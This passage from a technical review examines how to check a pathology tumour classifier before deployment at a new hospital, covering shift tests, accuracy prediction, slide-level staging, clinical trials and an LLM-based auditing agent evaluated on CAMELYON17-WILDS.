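Such a hospital also can't easily find out how much coverage it has lost. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) cites a bound under which the loss is at most the total variation distance between the nonconformity values in calibration and in use (0 if the two distributions are identical, 1 if they don't overlap). Computing those values requires the true labels. Tests for a change in the images don't need labels, but in that study they flagged a change on every task, whether coverage had collapsed or barely moved. A method that keeps adjusting its threshold restored coverage, but it produced substantially fewer informative sets and needs the true labels after the predictions are made.

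Ahmed and Namira accept this limit in their whole-slide tests. They treat each calibrated threshold as an empirical rule, measure how well it holds at every held-out hospital, and do not claim that it is guaranteed to hold at a new one.

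## Checking a new hospital before deployment

A hospital that wants to use a tumour classifier trained elsewhere usually has many slides of its own but few labels for them. The unlabelled slides can show whether the hospital's images differ from the training images and, roughly, whether the difference affects the classifier's outputs. They can't show how accurate the classifier is, because the same images and outputs are compatible with very different accuracies, depending on the true labels.

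### Testing whether the images differ

A two-sample test compares a set of patches from the training hospitals with a set from the new one. It raises an alarm if a difference this large would occur less than 5% of the time when both sets came from the same source. *Deep Hypothesis Tests Detect Clinically Relevant Subgroup Shifts in Medical Images* (Koch, Schürch and colleagues, 2023) compares three such tests, none of which needs tumour labels from the new hospital.

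- In the classifier test, a second network learns to tell the two sources apart. On patches held out from its training, the software takes the difference between the network's average scores for the two sources. It then shuffles the source tags many times to find out how large a difference chance can produce.
- In the kernel test, a network learns a measure of similarity $k$ between two patches. If $x$ stands for patches from one source and $y$ for patches from the other, the test statistic is the average of $k(x,x') + k(y,y') - 2k(x,y)$. This is near 0 when patches resemble the other source as much as their own.
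- The output test (a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test) uses the tumour classifier's own probabilities. For every value $p$, it compares the shares of patches with a tumour probability below $p$ in the two sets, and the statistic $D$ is the largest gap. This is the only one of the three that needs no patches from the new hospital for training.

Koch and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 tumour classifier on slides from all five CAMELYON17 hospitals. Its accuracy on held-out slides was 86.0% overall, with 92.6% at centre 0, 83.0% at Arnhem, 88.9% at Utrecht, 92.5% at centre 3 and 75.9% at LabPON. They then treated each hospital in turn as the only deployment site and compared samples of 10 to 500 patches from it with equally large samples from the five-hospital mixture.

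The classifier test detected every hospital very reliably, and the kernel test did well from about 50 patches. The output test was much weaker, and its success varied between hospitals. Koch and colleagues plot these detection rates without listing them, but they give exact figures for photographs of the retina:

| Change in the retinal photographs | Test | 10 images | 30 | 50 | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
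| Only lower-quality images | Classifier | 16% | 73% | 86% | 100% | 100% |
| Only lower-quality images | Kernel | 9% | 5% | 14% | 22% | 94% |
| Only patients with other eye diseases | Classifier | 68% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Only patients with other eye diseases | Kernel | 12% | 25% | 38% | 80% | 100% |
| Only female patients | Classifier | 7% | 28% | 58% | 78% | 100% |
| Only female patients | Kernel | 5% | 7% | 4% | 6% | 18% |

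The kernel test used smaller copies of the photographs, but the classifier test still did better when it used the small copies too.

Koch and colleagues measured a false alarm rate near the intended 5% on CAMELYON17, but they drew both samples from the same pool of patches, so the same slides supplied both. A hospital would compare different slides, which vary in patients and staining runs even when they come from one hospital. With enough patches, a test that treats patches as independent will flag that variation too. Shuffling source labels between whole slides instead of patches fixes this, but it requires more slides. With three slides per source, there are only 20 ways to split the six slides into two groups of three, so the test can barely reach the 5% level. Five slides per source allow 252 splits.

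An alarm also doesn't mean accuracy has fallen. The classifier test flagged centres 0 and 3, where the tumour classifier was over 6 points more accurate than on the mixture. Training on a hospital's slides doesn't guarantee high accuracy there either. LabPON had the lowest accuracy even though its slides were in the training set.

The output test uses the tumour classifier's own answers, but it reacts to harmless changes as well as harmful ones. The invented classifier from the referral example has scores that centre on 4 for tumour patches and −4 for normal ones. If a new stain lowers every score by 4, accuracy falls from 98% to 75% and $D$ is 0.34. If the scores for each type of patch stay the same but only 20% of the new hospital's patches contain tumour, instead of half, accuracy doesn't change and $D$ is 0.29. With 100 patches from each source, any value above about 0.19 raises an alarm,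 so the test would usually flag both changes.

### Measuring how the classifier reacts

Stacke, Eilertsen and colleagues (2019), in *A Closer Look at Domain Shift for Deep Learning in Histopathology*, proposed a measure of how far a new set of images moves a particular network's features. Their representation shift takes four steps:

1. Run patches from the training data through the network and record the average activation of each filter in the last convolutional layer, patch by patch.
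2. Do the same with patches from the new source.
3. For each filter, compute the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of values. With equal numbers of patches, this means sorting both sets and averaging the gaps between values of the same rank.
4. Average the distances over all $L$ filters:

$$R = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} W\big(p_i^{\text{train}},\, p_i^{\text{new}}\big) .$$

For example, if a filter has values of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 on three training patches and 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9 on three new ones, the gaps are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, and the distance is their average, 0.17.

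They tested the measure on CAMELYON17 with two small networks trained on slides from the three 3DHistech hospitals. The other two scanners, which they number 2 and 3, each served one hospital. The table gives mean accuracy in percent over three runs. CycleGAN, a network that redraws patches in another hospital's style, redrew all patches to look like those from Canisius-Wilhelmina Hospital.

| Network | Preparation of patches | Familiar scanner | Scanner 2 | Scanner 3 |
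|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | None | 88.0 | 51.2 | 78.4 |
| Simple | Colour augmentation | 87.2 | 80.2 | 82.3 |
| Simple | CycleGAN | 94.5 | 83.2 | 80.9 |
| Mini-GoogLeNet | None | 87.2 | 60.0 | 74.3 |
| Mini-GoogLeNet | Colour augmentation | 87.3 | 84.5 | 82.8 |
| Mini-GoogLeNet | CycleGAN | 91.0 | 83.4 | 78.2 |

(The simple network has no batch normalisation and still fell to chance on scanner 2, so stored channel statistics can't be the only cause of such failures.)

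Stacke and colleagues report a clear negative correlation between representation shift and accuracy, but no one-to-one relation. They plot it with a fitted line but give no coefficient. For example, CycleGAN greatly reduced the representation shift, yet accuracy on the new scanners was still about 11 points lower than on the familiar one. Stacke and colleagues call the measure coarse and recommend it for a first look at a new scanner.

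The looseness comes partly from the definition of $R$, which gives every filter equal weight, including those that the final layers ignore. A large change in a few important filters can therefore be averaged out. The scale of $R$ is also arbitrary, since doubling every activation in the last convolutional layer and halving the weights that follow doubles $R$ without changing any predictions. To interpret a value, a developer can compare it with $R$ between batches of slides from the same hospital, and with $R$ for each training hospital under a network trained on the others, where the loss of accuracy is known.

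### Should an unfamiliar stain raise an alarm?

Other detectors judge patches one at a time and flag those that look unlike the training data. *Are We Ready for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Digital Pathology?* (Oh, Falahkheirkhah and Bhargava) argues that detectors shouldn't flag patches for looking different when only the stain has changed. The paper distinguishes semantic shifts, where the correct label is not among the classes the model knows, from covariate shifts, where the image looks different but the label still applies. A model can't handle a tissue type outside its classes, so a detector should always flag it. But a robust model should still classify a tumour correctly when the stain is darker, and a detector that flags the image makes that robustness useless. The paper therefore proposes that, among covariate-shifted images, detectors flag only those the model gets wrong.

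A Gaussian process classified 97.3% of Utrecht's patches correctly. A detector that flagged every patch with Utrecht's stain would send all of them to a pathologist to find the 2.7% that the model had misclassified.

Oh and colleagues also criticise earlier studies on CAMELYON slides for using an easy two-class task and measures that depend on the model's accuracy. Their benchmark uses breast and colon tissue. They create semantic shifts by leaving some tissue classes out of training, and covariate shifts by adding artificial blur, colour changes and other damage. The table gives results for one network (ConvNeXt) on the colon images. The last column shows how well each score ranks errors below correct answers, where 0% is uninformative and 100% is perfect.

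| Score | AUROC for unseen tissue types | Ranking of errors on damaged images |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 86.2% | 63.5% |
| Mahalanobis distance to training features | 92.8% | 37.9% |
| Distance to nearest training patches | 92.7% | 51.0% |
| ViM (unusual features combined with the raw scores) | 92.8% | 40.9% |
| Entropy of an ensemble of four | 89.4% | 62.2% |

Distance from the training data detects new tissue types better than softmax confidence does, but softmax confidence is better at finding errors on familiar tissue that looks different. The study didn't include real differences between hospitals, but the Mahalanobis score, which measures distance from the training data, also did worse than softmax confidence at Utrecht in tests by Jaeger and colleagues.

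Their objection is convincing for a rule that rejects individual patches, but less so for a one-off check of a whole hospital. Koch and colleagues intend an alarm from their tests to lead to an investigation, which the classifier may well pass. A check based on confidence alone would also miss the worst case, in which a new stain makes the classifier confidently label tumour patches as normal.

### Predicting accuracy from confidence

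Several methods try to predict accuracy at a new site from unlabelled images. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, compared the following:

- Average confidence takes the model's mean confidence on the new images as its accuracy.
- Difference of confidences starts from the accuracy on familiar data and subtracts the fall in mean confidence.
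- Disagreement trains the model twice with different seeds and takes the share of new images on which the two copies disagree as the error rate.
- Average thresholded confidence, their own method, first finds a threshold on familiar data such that the share of images below it equals the error rate. The share of new images below the same threshold is then the predicted error rate.

The table shows how far the predictions were from the true accuracy, in percentage points, after temperature scaling on familiar data.

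| Test data | Average confidence | Difference of confidences | Disagreement | Thresholded confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images, later years | 12.8 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| Cell microscopy, including new batches | 4.8 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 4.5 |
| Photos of living things, familiar subtypes | 10.5 | 10.1 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| Photos of living things, new subtypes | 26.1 | 25.7 | 23.5 | 11.4 |

Thresholded confidence was the most accurate method in every row, but an error of 11 points would be far too large for deciding whether to deploy a model at a hospital. The satellite and microscopy images come from WILDS, but Garg and colleagues didn't test CAMELYON17-WILDS, so these figures don't show how well the methods would work on it.

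They also prove that no method can predict accuracy under every kind of shift. Even if we knew the labelled training distribution and the distribution of new images exactly, we couldn't work out the accuracy without an assumption about how labels depend on images at the new site. Each method makes such an assumption. Using average confidence as the prediction assumes that the model is calibrated at the new site, and the prediction's error is exactly the gap between accuracy and mean confidence that signed ECE measures. The small neural network on Phikon features had a confidence near 1 on almost every Utrecht patch, so this method would have predicted nearly 100% accuracy, while the actual accuracy was 81%.

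Thresholded confidence can tolerate poor calibration, provided that wrong answers above the threshold are as numerous as right answers below it. A shift of all the scores towards "normal" breaks this balance. With the invented classifier on balanced patches, the predictions are as follows:

| Scores at the new hospital | True accuracy | Average confidence | Difference of confidences | Thresholded confidence |
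|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 98% | 94% | 98% | 98% |
| All 4 lower | 75% | 89% | 93% | 92% |
| All 8 lower | 51% | 97% | 101% | 99% |

After the larger shift, the classifier is barely better than guessing, but two of the three methods predict that it has improved. Disagreement fails in the same way if the stain shifts the predictions of both copies of the model together. Temperature scaling can't fix thresholded confidence here, because with two classes it doesn't change how the patches rank by confidence, so the predicted accuracy stays the same.

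### Combining predictions with a few labels

Prediction-powered inference uses a small labelled sample to correct an estimate from many model outputs. To estimate a model's accuracy, let $c$ be its confidence on a patch and let $r$ be 1 if its answer is correct and 0 if not. With $N$ unlabelled and $n$ labelled patches,

$$\hat a = \frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N} c_j + \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(r_i - c_i) .$$

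The first term is the average-confidence estimate, and the second uses the labels to estimate and remove its error. If the labelled patches are a random sample of the same pool, the result is right on average no matter how badly calibrated the model is, although a poor model makes the interval wider.

*Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* applied the method to CAMELYON17-WILDS to estimate the share of patches containing tumour, rather than accuracy. It pooled the patches from Arnhem and Utrecht, half of which contain tumour. Its retrained DenseNet-121, which was only 67% accurate at Utrecht, gave the pooled patches an average tumour probability of 0.339, so the estimate had to be corrected upward by about 0.16 using the labels.

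The study drew between 25 and 500 labelled patches at random, 200 times for each number, and compared several versions of the method with the plain average of the labels. One version, PPI++, multiplies the model's contribution by a weight that can fall to zero if the model is useless. The transfer-calibrated versions also use the labels to learn where the model errs, based on its output, the patch's position and which slide the patch came from. They fit this correction on four fifths of the labels and apply it to the remaining fifth, repeating this for each fifth so that the correction is never checked on labels used to fit it.

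| Method, 100 labels | Mean squared error relative to labels alone | Interval width relative to labels alone |
|---|---|---|
| PPI++ | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Transfer-calibrated, one weight | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Transfer-calibrated, two weights | 0.72 | 0.78 |

When half the patches contain tumour, 100 labels alone give a 95% interval of about ±10 percentage points. The best version of the method narrows this to about ±8, matching the precision of about 139 labels alone, which is useful but hardly a substitute for more labels. With 200 or more labels, the relative error of the transfer-calibrated versions fell to between 0.53 and 0.58. The unweighted method was worse than labels alone at several sample sizes. Across this dataset and a satellite one, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true value between 88% and 99% of the time.

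These intervals apply to the pool of patches from 20 slides, not to a new patient. The random draws also spread the labels across all the slides. A hospital that labelled 100 patches from only two slides would have a much smaller effective sample.

The method probably saves fewer labels when estimating accuracy. With a large unlabelled pool and the best weight, it reduces the variance by a fraction equal to the squared correlation between the model's output and the quantity of interest. For accuracy, this is the correlation between the model's confidence and whether its prediction is correct. Jaeger and colleagues' ResNet-50 had an $\text{AUROC}_f$ of 0.712 at Utrecht. Under the bell-curve assumption used for referral, the squared correlation is about 0.11, so 100 labels with the method would give about the same precision as 112 without it. Where confidence predicts errors poorly, a hospital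 still needs almost as many labels.

### An order for the checks

A hospital should first set the lowest accuracy it will accept on tumour patches and on normal patches. It can then start with the checks that take the least effort and use the results to decide how to use its labels.

1. Collect unlabelled slides from at least 20 patients and several staining days, plus slides from the training hospitals that played no part in training. Run a two-sample test that shuffles whole slides. An alarm justifies looking for a cause, such as a new scanner or a different share of tumour. Silence justifies no conclusion about accuracy.
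2. Compute the representation shift and the share of patches called tumour, and compare both with their usual variation between training hospitals. Unusual values are a reason to label more slides, or to adapt the model before spending labels on a test.
3. Predict accuracy from confidence. A prediction below the acceptable level is a reason to stop and investigate. A high prediction doesn't justify using the model, because a large shift can produce one.
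4. Choose slides at random, adding enough known positive ones to measure missed tumour, and have a pathologist label random patches on each. Compute accuracy slide by slide, for tumour and normal patches separately. With the 9-point variation between slides assumed earlier, 25 slides give a 95% interval of about ±4 points. The hospital can accept the model if the whole interval lies above its limit, and only for the scanner and staining protocol it tested.
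5. If the model fails, recalibrate or retrain it, then repeat the fourth step on slides from other patients.

A model can perform well on average and still occasionally fail badly. If there are no bad failures among 25 randomly chosen slides, the model could still fail badly on up to 11% of the hospital's slides, at 95% confidence.

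## From patches to slides and patients

A surgeon needs to know the patient's stage, which depends on how many lymph nodes contain tumour and how large the metastases are. Software derives the stage from thousands of patch probabilities, and the way it combines them determines which patch errors affect the result.

### From a heat map to a stage

Jarkman, Karlberg and colleagues (2022), in *Generalization of Deep Learning in Digital Pathology*, went from patches to slide labels in three steps:

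1. The network gives every position on the slide a tumour probability. Together these form a heat map.
2. The software outlines the regions with high probabilities and discards any less than 0.2 mm across, since these are most likely isolated tumour cells.
3. The largest remaining region determines the label, with the usual 2 mm limit between a micrometastasis and a macrometastasis. If no region remains, the slide is negative.

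The CAMELYON17 challenge then combined each patient's five slide labels into a stage. If there is at least one macrometastasis, the stage is pN1 when one to three nodes contain metastases larger than isolated tumour cells, and pN2 when four or five do. If there are micrometastases but no macrometastases, the stage is pN1mi.

Suppose a slide of healthy tissue has 10,000 patches, which cover about 9 mm² at the spacing used in CAMELYON17-WILDS. A network that wrongly flags 1% of normal patches raises 100 false alarms on it, and their effect depends on where they lie. If they are scattered, nearly all form regions far smaller than 0.2 mm, which the second step removes. If they all lie on one germinal centre (a rounded cluster of dividing immune cells, normal in a lymph node), they form a region about 0.34 mm across, and the software reports a micrometastasis.

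Whether missed tumour changes the stage also depends on the size of the metastasis. If a network misses the outer 0.15 mm of a metastasis 2.2 mm wide, it still finds about 75% of the area, but the detected region is only 1.9 mm wide and the stage can drop from pN1 to pN1mi. Missing a quarter of a 10 mm metastasis at its edge doesn't change the stage. The variational Gaussian process that missed 30% of Utrecht's tumour patches could therefore have caused many wrong stages or none.

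Simpler ways of combining patches also have problems. Averaging all the probabilities on a slide hides small metastases. If normal patches average 0.02, five tumour patches at 0.99 raise the mean of 10,000 patches from 0.0200 to 0.0205, and a slightly darker stain on a healthy slide could easily raise it as much. Taking the highest probability detects those five patches, but a single confident error makes a healthy slide positive. If errors are independent, keeping 95% of healthy slides negative requires the network to wrongly flag no more than about five normal patches in a million.

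Calibrated patch probabilities don't guarantee a calibrated slide probability. Suppose each of the 10,000 patches on a slide has a tumour probability of 0.001, and that this is correct on average across slides. If patches were independent, the chance of tumour somewhere on the slide would be $1 - 0.999^{10{,}000}$, or over 99.99%. But tumour patches come in clusters. If every slide with tumour had exactly 100 tumour patches, the same patch probabilities would mean that only one slide in ten had tumour. To check whether slide probabilities are calibrated, a hospital has to compare them with the diagnoses of many slides.

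Nobody can use CAMELYON17-WILDS to measure how often a model correctly labels a healthy slide as tumour-free, because all 50 outlined slides contain tumour. Even the "normal" patches come from these slides. Jarkman and colleagues count 16 of the 50 as having only isolated tumour cells.

### How rare tumour patches are

In routine work, tumour patches probably make up closer to 1% of the total than the benchmark's 50%, though this is a rough estimate. A slide with 1 cm² of tissue has about 110,000 patch positions. A metastasis 0.2 mm across covers about 35 of them (0.03%), and one 2 mm across covers about 3,500 (3%). Targeted Oncology's *Less Money and Time for Sentinel Lymph Node Detection With AI* reports that 59 of 190 sentinel-node specimens in a trial at UMC Utrecht contained metastases. If each of those had a 2 mm metastasis on every slide, about 1% of all patches would contain tumour.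 This share would increase with the size of the metastases.

The difference matters even for the sampled Gaussian process, which wrongly flagged only about 2.3% of Utrecht's normal patches. When half the patches contain tumour, 98% of its flags are correct, but if only 1% did, about 30% would be. A healthy slide of 10,000 patches would have about 230 false alarms.

### A CAMELYON model in Sweden

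Jarkman and colleagues tested a DenseNet on whole slides from a new hospital, Linköping University Hospital. A group at Radboud had trained the model on CAMELYON slides from all five Dutch hospitals, with strong colour augmentation. Some of the Linköping slides came from sentinel-node operations, as in training. Others came from axillary dissections, in which the surgeon removes as many nodes from the armpit as possible, often after tumour has been found in the sentinel node. The study left out slides with only isolated tumour cells.

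They then retrained the network on the Dutch and Swedish slides together, sampling more patches from healthy regions that an earlier version had mistaken for tumour in the axillary slides.

The table gives slide-level AUROC, based on the highest probability on each slide, and a lesion score. The lesion score is the share of metastases found, averaged over six settings that allow between a quarter and eight false alarms per tumour-free slide.

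| Test slides (positive / negative) | AUROC, original | AUROC, retrained | Lesion score, original | Lesion score, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAMELYON16 (49 / 80) | 0.969 | 0.981 | 0.838 | 0.825 |
| CAMELYON17 (10 / 260) | 0.997 | 0.976 | 0.967 | 0.910 |
| Linköping, sentinel (17 / 34) | 0.929 | 0.972 | 0.744 | 0.774 |
| Linköping, axillary (7 / 10) | 0.898 | 1.000 | 0.503 | 0.758 |

The original network did worse on both Swedish sets, but the only statistically significant drop from CAMELYON16 was in the lesion score on axillary slides. The drop on sentinel slides may be due to the mix of cancers rather than the laboratory. Lobular cancers made up 35% of the positive sentinel slides from Linköping and 12% of those in CAMELYON16. Without them, the original network had an AUROC of 0.992 and a lesion score of 0.844 at Linköping, about the same as on the Dutch slides. A hospital that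 started treating more patients with lobular cancer could see a similar drop without changing its stain or scanner.

On 259 tumour-free axillary slides, however, the original network made 9,088 false detections, about 35 per slide. Retraining on local data cut that to 327, or 1.3 per slide, which is the clearest benefit of retraining. The lesion score for axillary slides also rose a lot, but with only seven positive slides the gain wasn't significant.

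A pathologist reviewed the retrained network's mistakes and found that the most common causes were histiocytes (immune cells that can be large and pale), followed by blood vessels, germinal centres and the fibrous capsule around the node. The original network also flagged fat necrosis and reactions to foreign material on the axillary slides. Both are after-effects of surgery, so sentinel nodes rarely show them. This shift comes from the patients' treatment history, and colour augmentation would not have prepared the network for it.

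A model with a good AUROC can still give unusable diagnoses. The retrained network had AUROCs of 0.972 and 1.000 on the two Swedish test sets, but it labelled 18 of the 43 negative slides as micrometastases. The scores ranked the slides well, but the cut-off was badly placed, as it was for the variational Gaussian process at Utrecht. If slides were independent, a healthy patient with five slides would have about a 7% chance of having all five labelled negative.

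The network labelled all 24 positive slides positive, though with so few slides the true miss rate could still be as high as 12%. It also found a micrometastasis that both the hospital and the study's annotators had missed. On five slides it missed areas of tumour the size of a micrometastasis, but it still labelled those slides positive because it detected tumour elsewhere on them.

### What pathologists saw in the trials

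The most direct clinical evidence for this use is CONFIDENT-B, a trial at UMC Utrecht, which appears to be the WILDS test centre. According to the trial's registry entry, ISRCTN's *Using artificial intelligence to help doctors and scientists in the lab* (2023), pathologists alternated between periods of about two weeks with and without AI assistance. The trial was not randomised. The laboratory kept the usual antibody stain for slides that looked tumour-free, so a software failure was unlikely to harm a patient.

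The software was a commercial product. Visiopharm's *Metastasis Detection, AI* describes red, orange and yellow outlines for a high, medium and low probability of metastasis. So the pathologists saw a form of uncertainty estimate, with three coarse levels.

Targeted Oncology gives these results, from 90 specimens without assistance and 100 with it:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Macrometastases found before the extra stain | 92.3% | 100% |
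| Micrometastases found | 50% | 80% |
| Isolated tumour cells found | 0% | 27.3% |
| Negative readings that were correct | 78.9% | 88.2% |
| Reading time per specimen | 6 min 4 s | 3 min 45 s |

The main outcome, the number of antibody stains used per positive case, fell by 32%. The time saving is convincing, but the detection rates are based on very few cases (27.3% corresponds to 3 out of 11), and the two columns are for different patients.

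Nearly 12% of the specimens that AI-assisted pathologists first read as negative did contain tumour cells, though many of these were presumably isolated cells with little effect on treatment. The antibody stain was therefore still necessary, and UMC Utrecht's account that it confirmed the AI had worked correctly is generous. The hospital's pathologists now use the software as standard.

The trial's ISRCTN entry lists the pathologists' own diagnostic confidence, on a five-point scale, as an outcome, but no measure of whether the software's probabilities were right. Counting how often red and yellow outlines contained tumour would take little work, and a second hospital could repeat the count to see whether red outlines contained tumour as often there. The trial's design also made it impossible to calculate specificity. *AI for pathologists*, a retrospective study of the same company's software,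 had antibody stains for all 172 of its slides, but it excluded poorly stained slides, artefacts and equivocal diagnoses, where a good warning would be most useful.

*Artificial intelligence-based pathological model for pan-cancer lymph node metastasis detection* (2026) is a much larger prospective study. It trained a model called PanCAM at one hospital in Guangzhou and tested it prospectively on 1,389 patients at nine Chinese hospitals. Sensitivity ranged from 0.93 to 1.00 between hospitals. It is useful that the paper reports intervals as well as this range, because the interval for the hospital at 0.93 ran from 0.78 to 0.99. PanCAM also found 21 patients with metastases that pathologists had missed, and its sensitivity on CAMELYON16 was 0.96. The study was observational, and BiotechHunter's *Development and Prospective Validation of a Digital Pathology-based Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic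 Model* describes the output only as "with or without lymphatic metastasis". There is no sign that the study used uncertainty estimates.

*High-sensitivity pan-cancer AI assessment of lymph node metastasis via uncertainty quantification* (2026) builds uncertainty estimates into the workflow. Using them reduced the review burden on negative nodes by 73.2%, and the tests included tumours from seven organs absent from training. This is close to the referral scheme that patch-level studies are meant to support. However, a new organ is a different kind of shift from a new hospital, so the reduction may not carry over to new hospitals.

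### An auditing agent tested on the benchmark

Researchers in clinical-AI safety also use CAMELYON17-WILDS to simulate moving a model to a new hospital. *An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI* (Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) presents ModelAuditor, an agent based on the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The user describes where an image classifier will be used. Two sub-agents then debate which performance measures suit that setting, and which of 22 image changes, such as blur, compression and altered hue. The software applies the chosen changes to a tenth of the user's data, and the agent writes a report that suggests augmentations for retraining. An audit takes under ten minutes and costs about half a dollar.

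They tested the suggestions on four networks, with three seeds each. AutoAugment is a generic augmentation recipe developed for everyday photos. Each cell gives balanced accuracy at the held-out hospital, then the Brier score.

| Network | No augmentation | AutoAugment | Agent's augmentations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 87.1% / 0.102 | 91.8% / 0.069 | 95.3% / 0.038 |
| ResNet-152 | 88.5% / 0.097 | 93.5% / 0.057 | 94.9% / 0.040 |
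| VGG-19 | 95.2% / 0.043 | 96.2% / 0.031 | 96.3% / 0.030 |
| Vision transformer | 73.8% / 0.241 | 86.4% / 0.109 | 88.4% / 0.090 |

(The Brier scores are half the published ones, which must sum over both classes, because a one-class score can't reach 0.48 at 74% accuracy.)

The agent's augmentations clearly beat no augmentation for most of the networks. For three of the four, including the transformer, they recovered 60% to 70% of the accuracy lost at the new hospital. Their lead over AutoAugment is larger than the noise only for ResNet-50. The main advice, to vary the stain during training, has been the standard remedy on these slides since 2019.

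The Brier scores improved mostly because the networks made fewer mistakes. A network that is always completely confident has a Brier score equal to its error rate. ResNet-50's Brier score was 79% of its error rate before retraining and 81% after, so its confidence estimates became no more useful for identifying the remaining mistakes.

It is unclear how Kuhn and Buettner split the data. In one place they describe training on four hospitals and testing on a fifth. In another, they describe training on two of the three official training hospitals and using the third for "in-distribution" results. In that case, the third hospital would also be new to the networks, and their 98% to 99% accuracy there would be surprisingly high. Under either description, the figures aren't comparable with results from the official split.

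From a safety point of view, the split and the second audit worry me most. In that audit, a fresh copy of the agent examined the retrained transformer and concluded that it could "perform consistently with different scanning equipment and preparation methods". But the transformer's accuracy fell from 98.1% on in-distribution patches to 88.4% at the held-out hospital. Tests with simulated colour changes can find weaknesses, but passing them is weak evidence that a model will be safe at a real hospital. Kuhn and Buettner themselves say that simulated shifts can't be exhaustive and recommend monitoring after deployment.

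### Judging a claim of reliable uncertainty

Regulation offers only limited help. Kuhn and Buettner write that the EU's AI Act and guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration mandate systematic audits, but they cite a 2021 legislative proposal and a 2021 action plan, neither of which was binding. The Act as adopted in 2024 requires makers of high-risk systems to state accuracy levels in the instructions for use, along with known circumstances that could change them. A new scanner or staining protocol is an obvious candidate. A buyer can reasonably ask for accuracy figures for each hospital, and for calibration results.

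For a paper that claims reliable uncertainty under hospital shift, these are the checks worth making:

| Look for | Fault that could otherwise pass |
|---|---|
| The hospitals used for training, tuning and testing, with patch counts | Labels from the "unseen" hospital helped to choose or correct the model |
| Calibration and test patches from different slides | Overlapping tissue makes the correction look better than it is |
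| Separate results for each hospital | Overconfidence at one hospital cancels underconfidence at another |
| At least ten seeds, with their spread | One lucky run |
| Intervals from resampling slides | Tens of thousands of patches from ten slides give a false impression of precision |
| Accuracy and missed tumour beside every calibration score | A low calibration error that comes only from making few mistakes |
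| Calibration of the tumour probability as well as the predicted class | A shift of all scores towards "normal" |
| A baseline with colour augmentation, temperature scaling and plain softmax confidence | The new method gets credit for a standard remedy |
| A referral threshold fixed before the test | Referral rates and missed errors that change at the new hospital |
| Set sizes and single-label errors beside conformal coverage | Coverage achieved by giving most patches both labels |
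| Tumour-free slides and a realistic share of tumour | Hundreds of false alarms on a healthy slide |
| Slide-level results by size of metastasis | Large, easy tumours hide failures on small ones |
| Evidence that pathologists saw the uncertainty and acted on it | A better score that changes no diagnosis |
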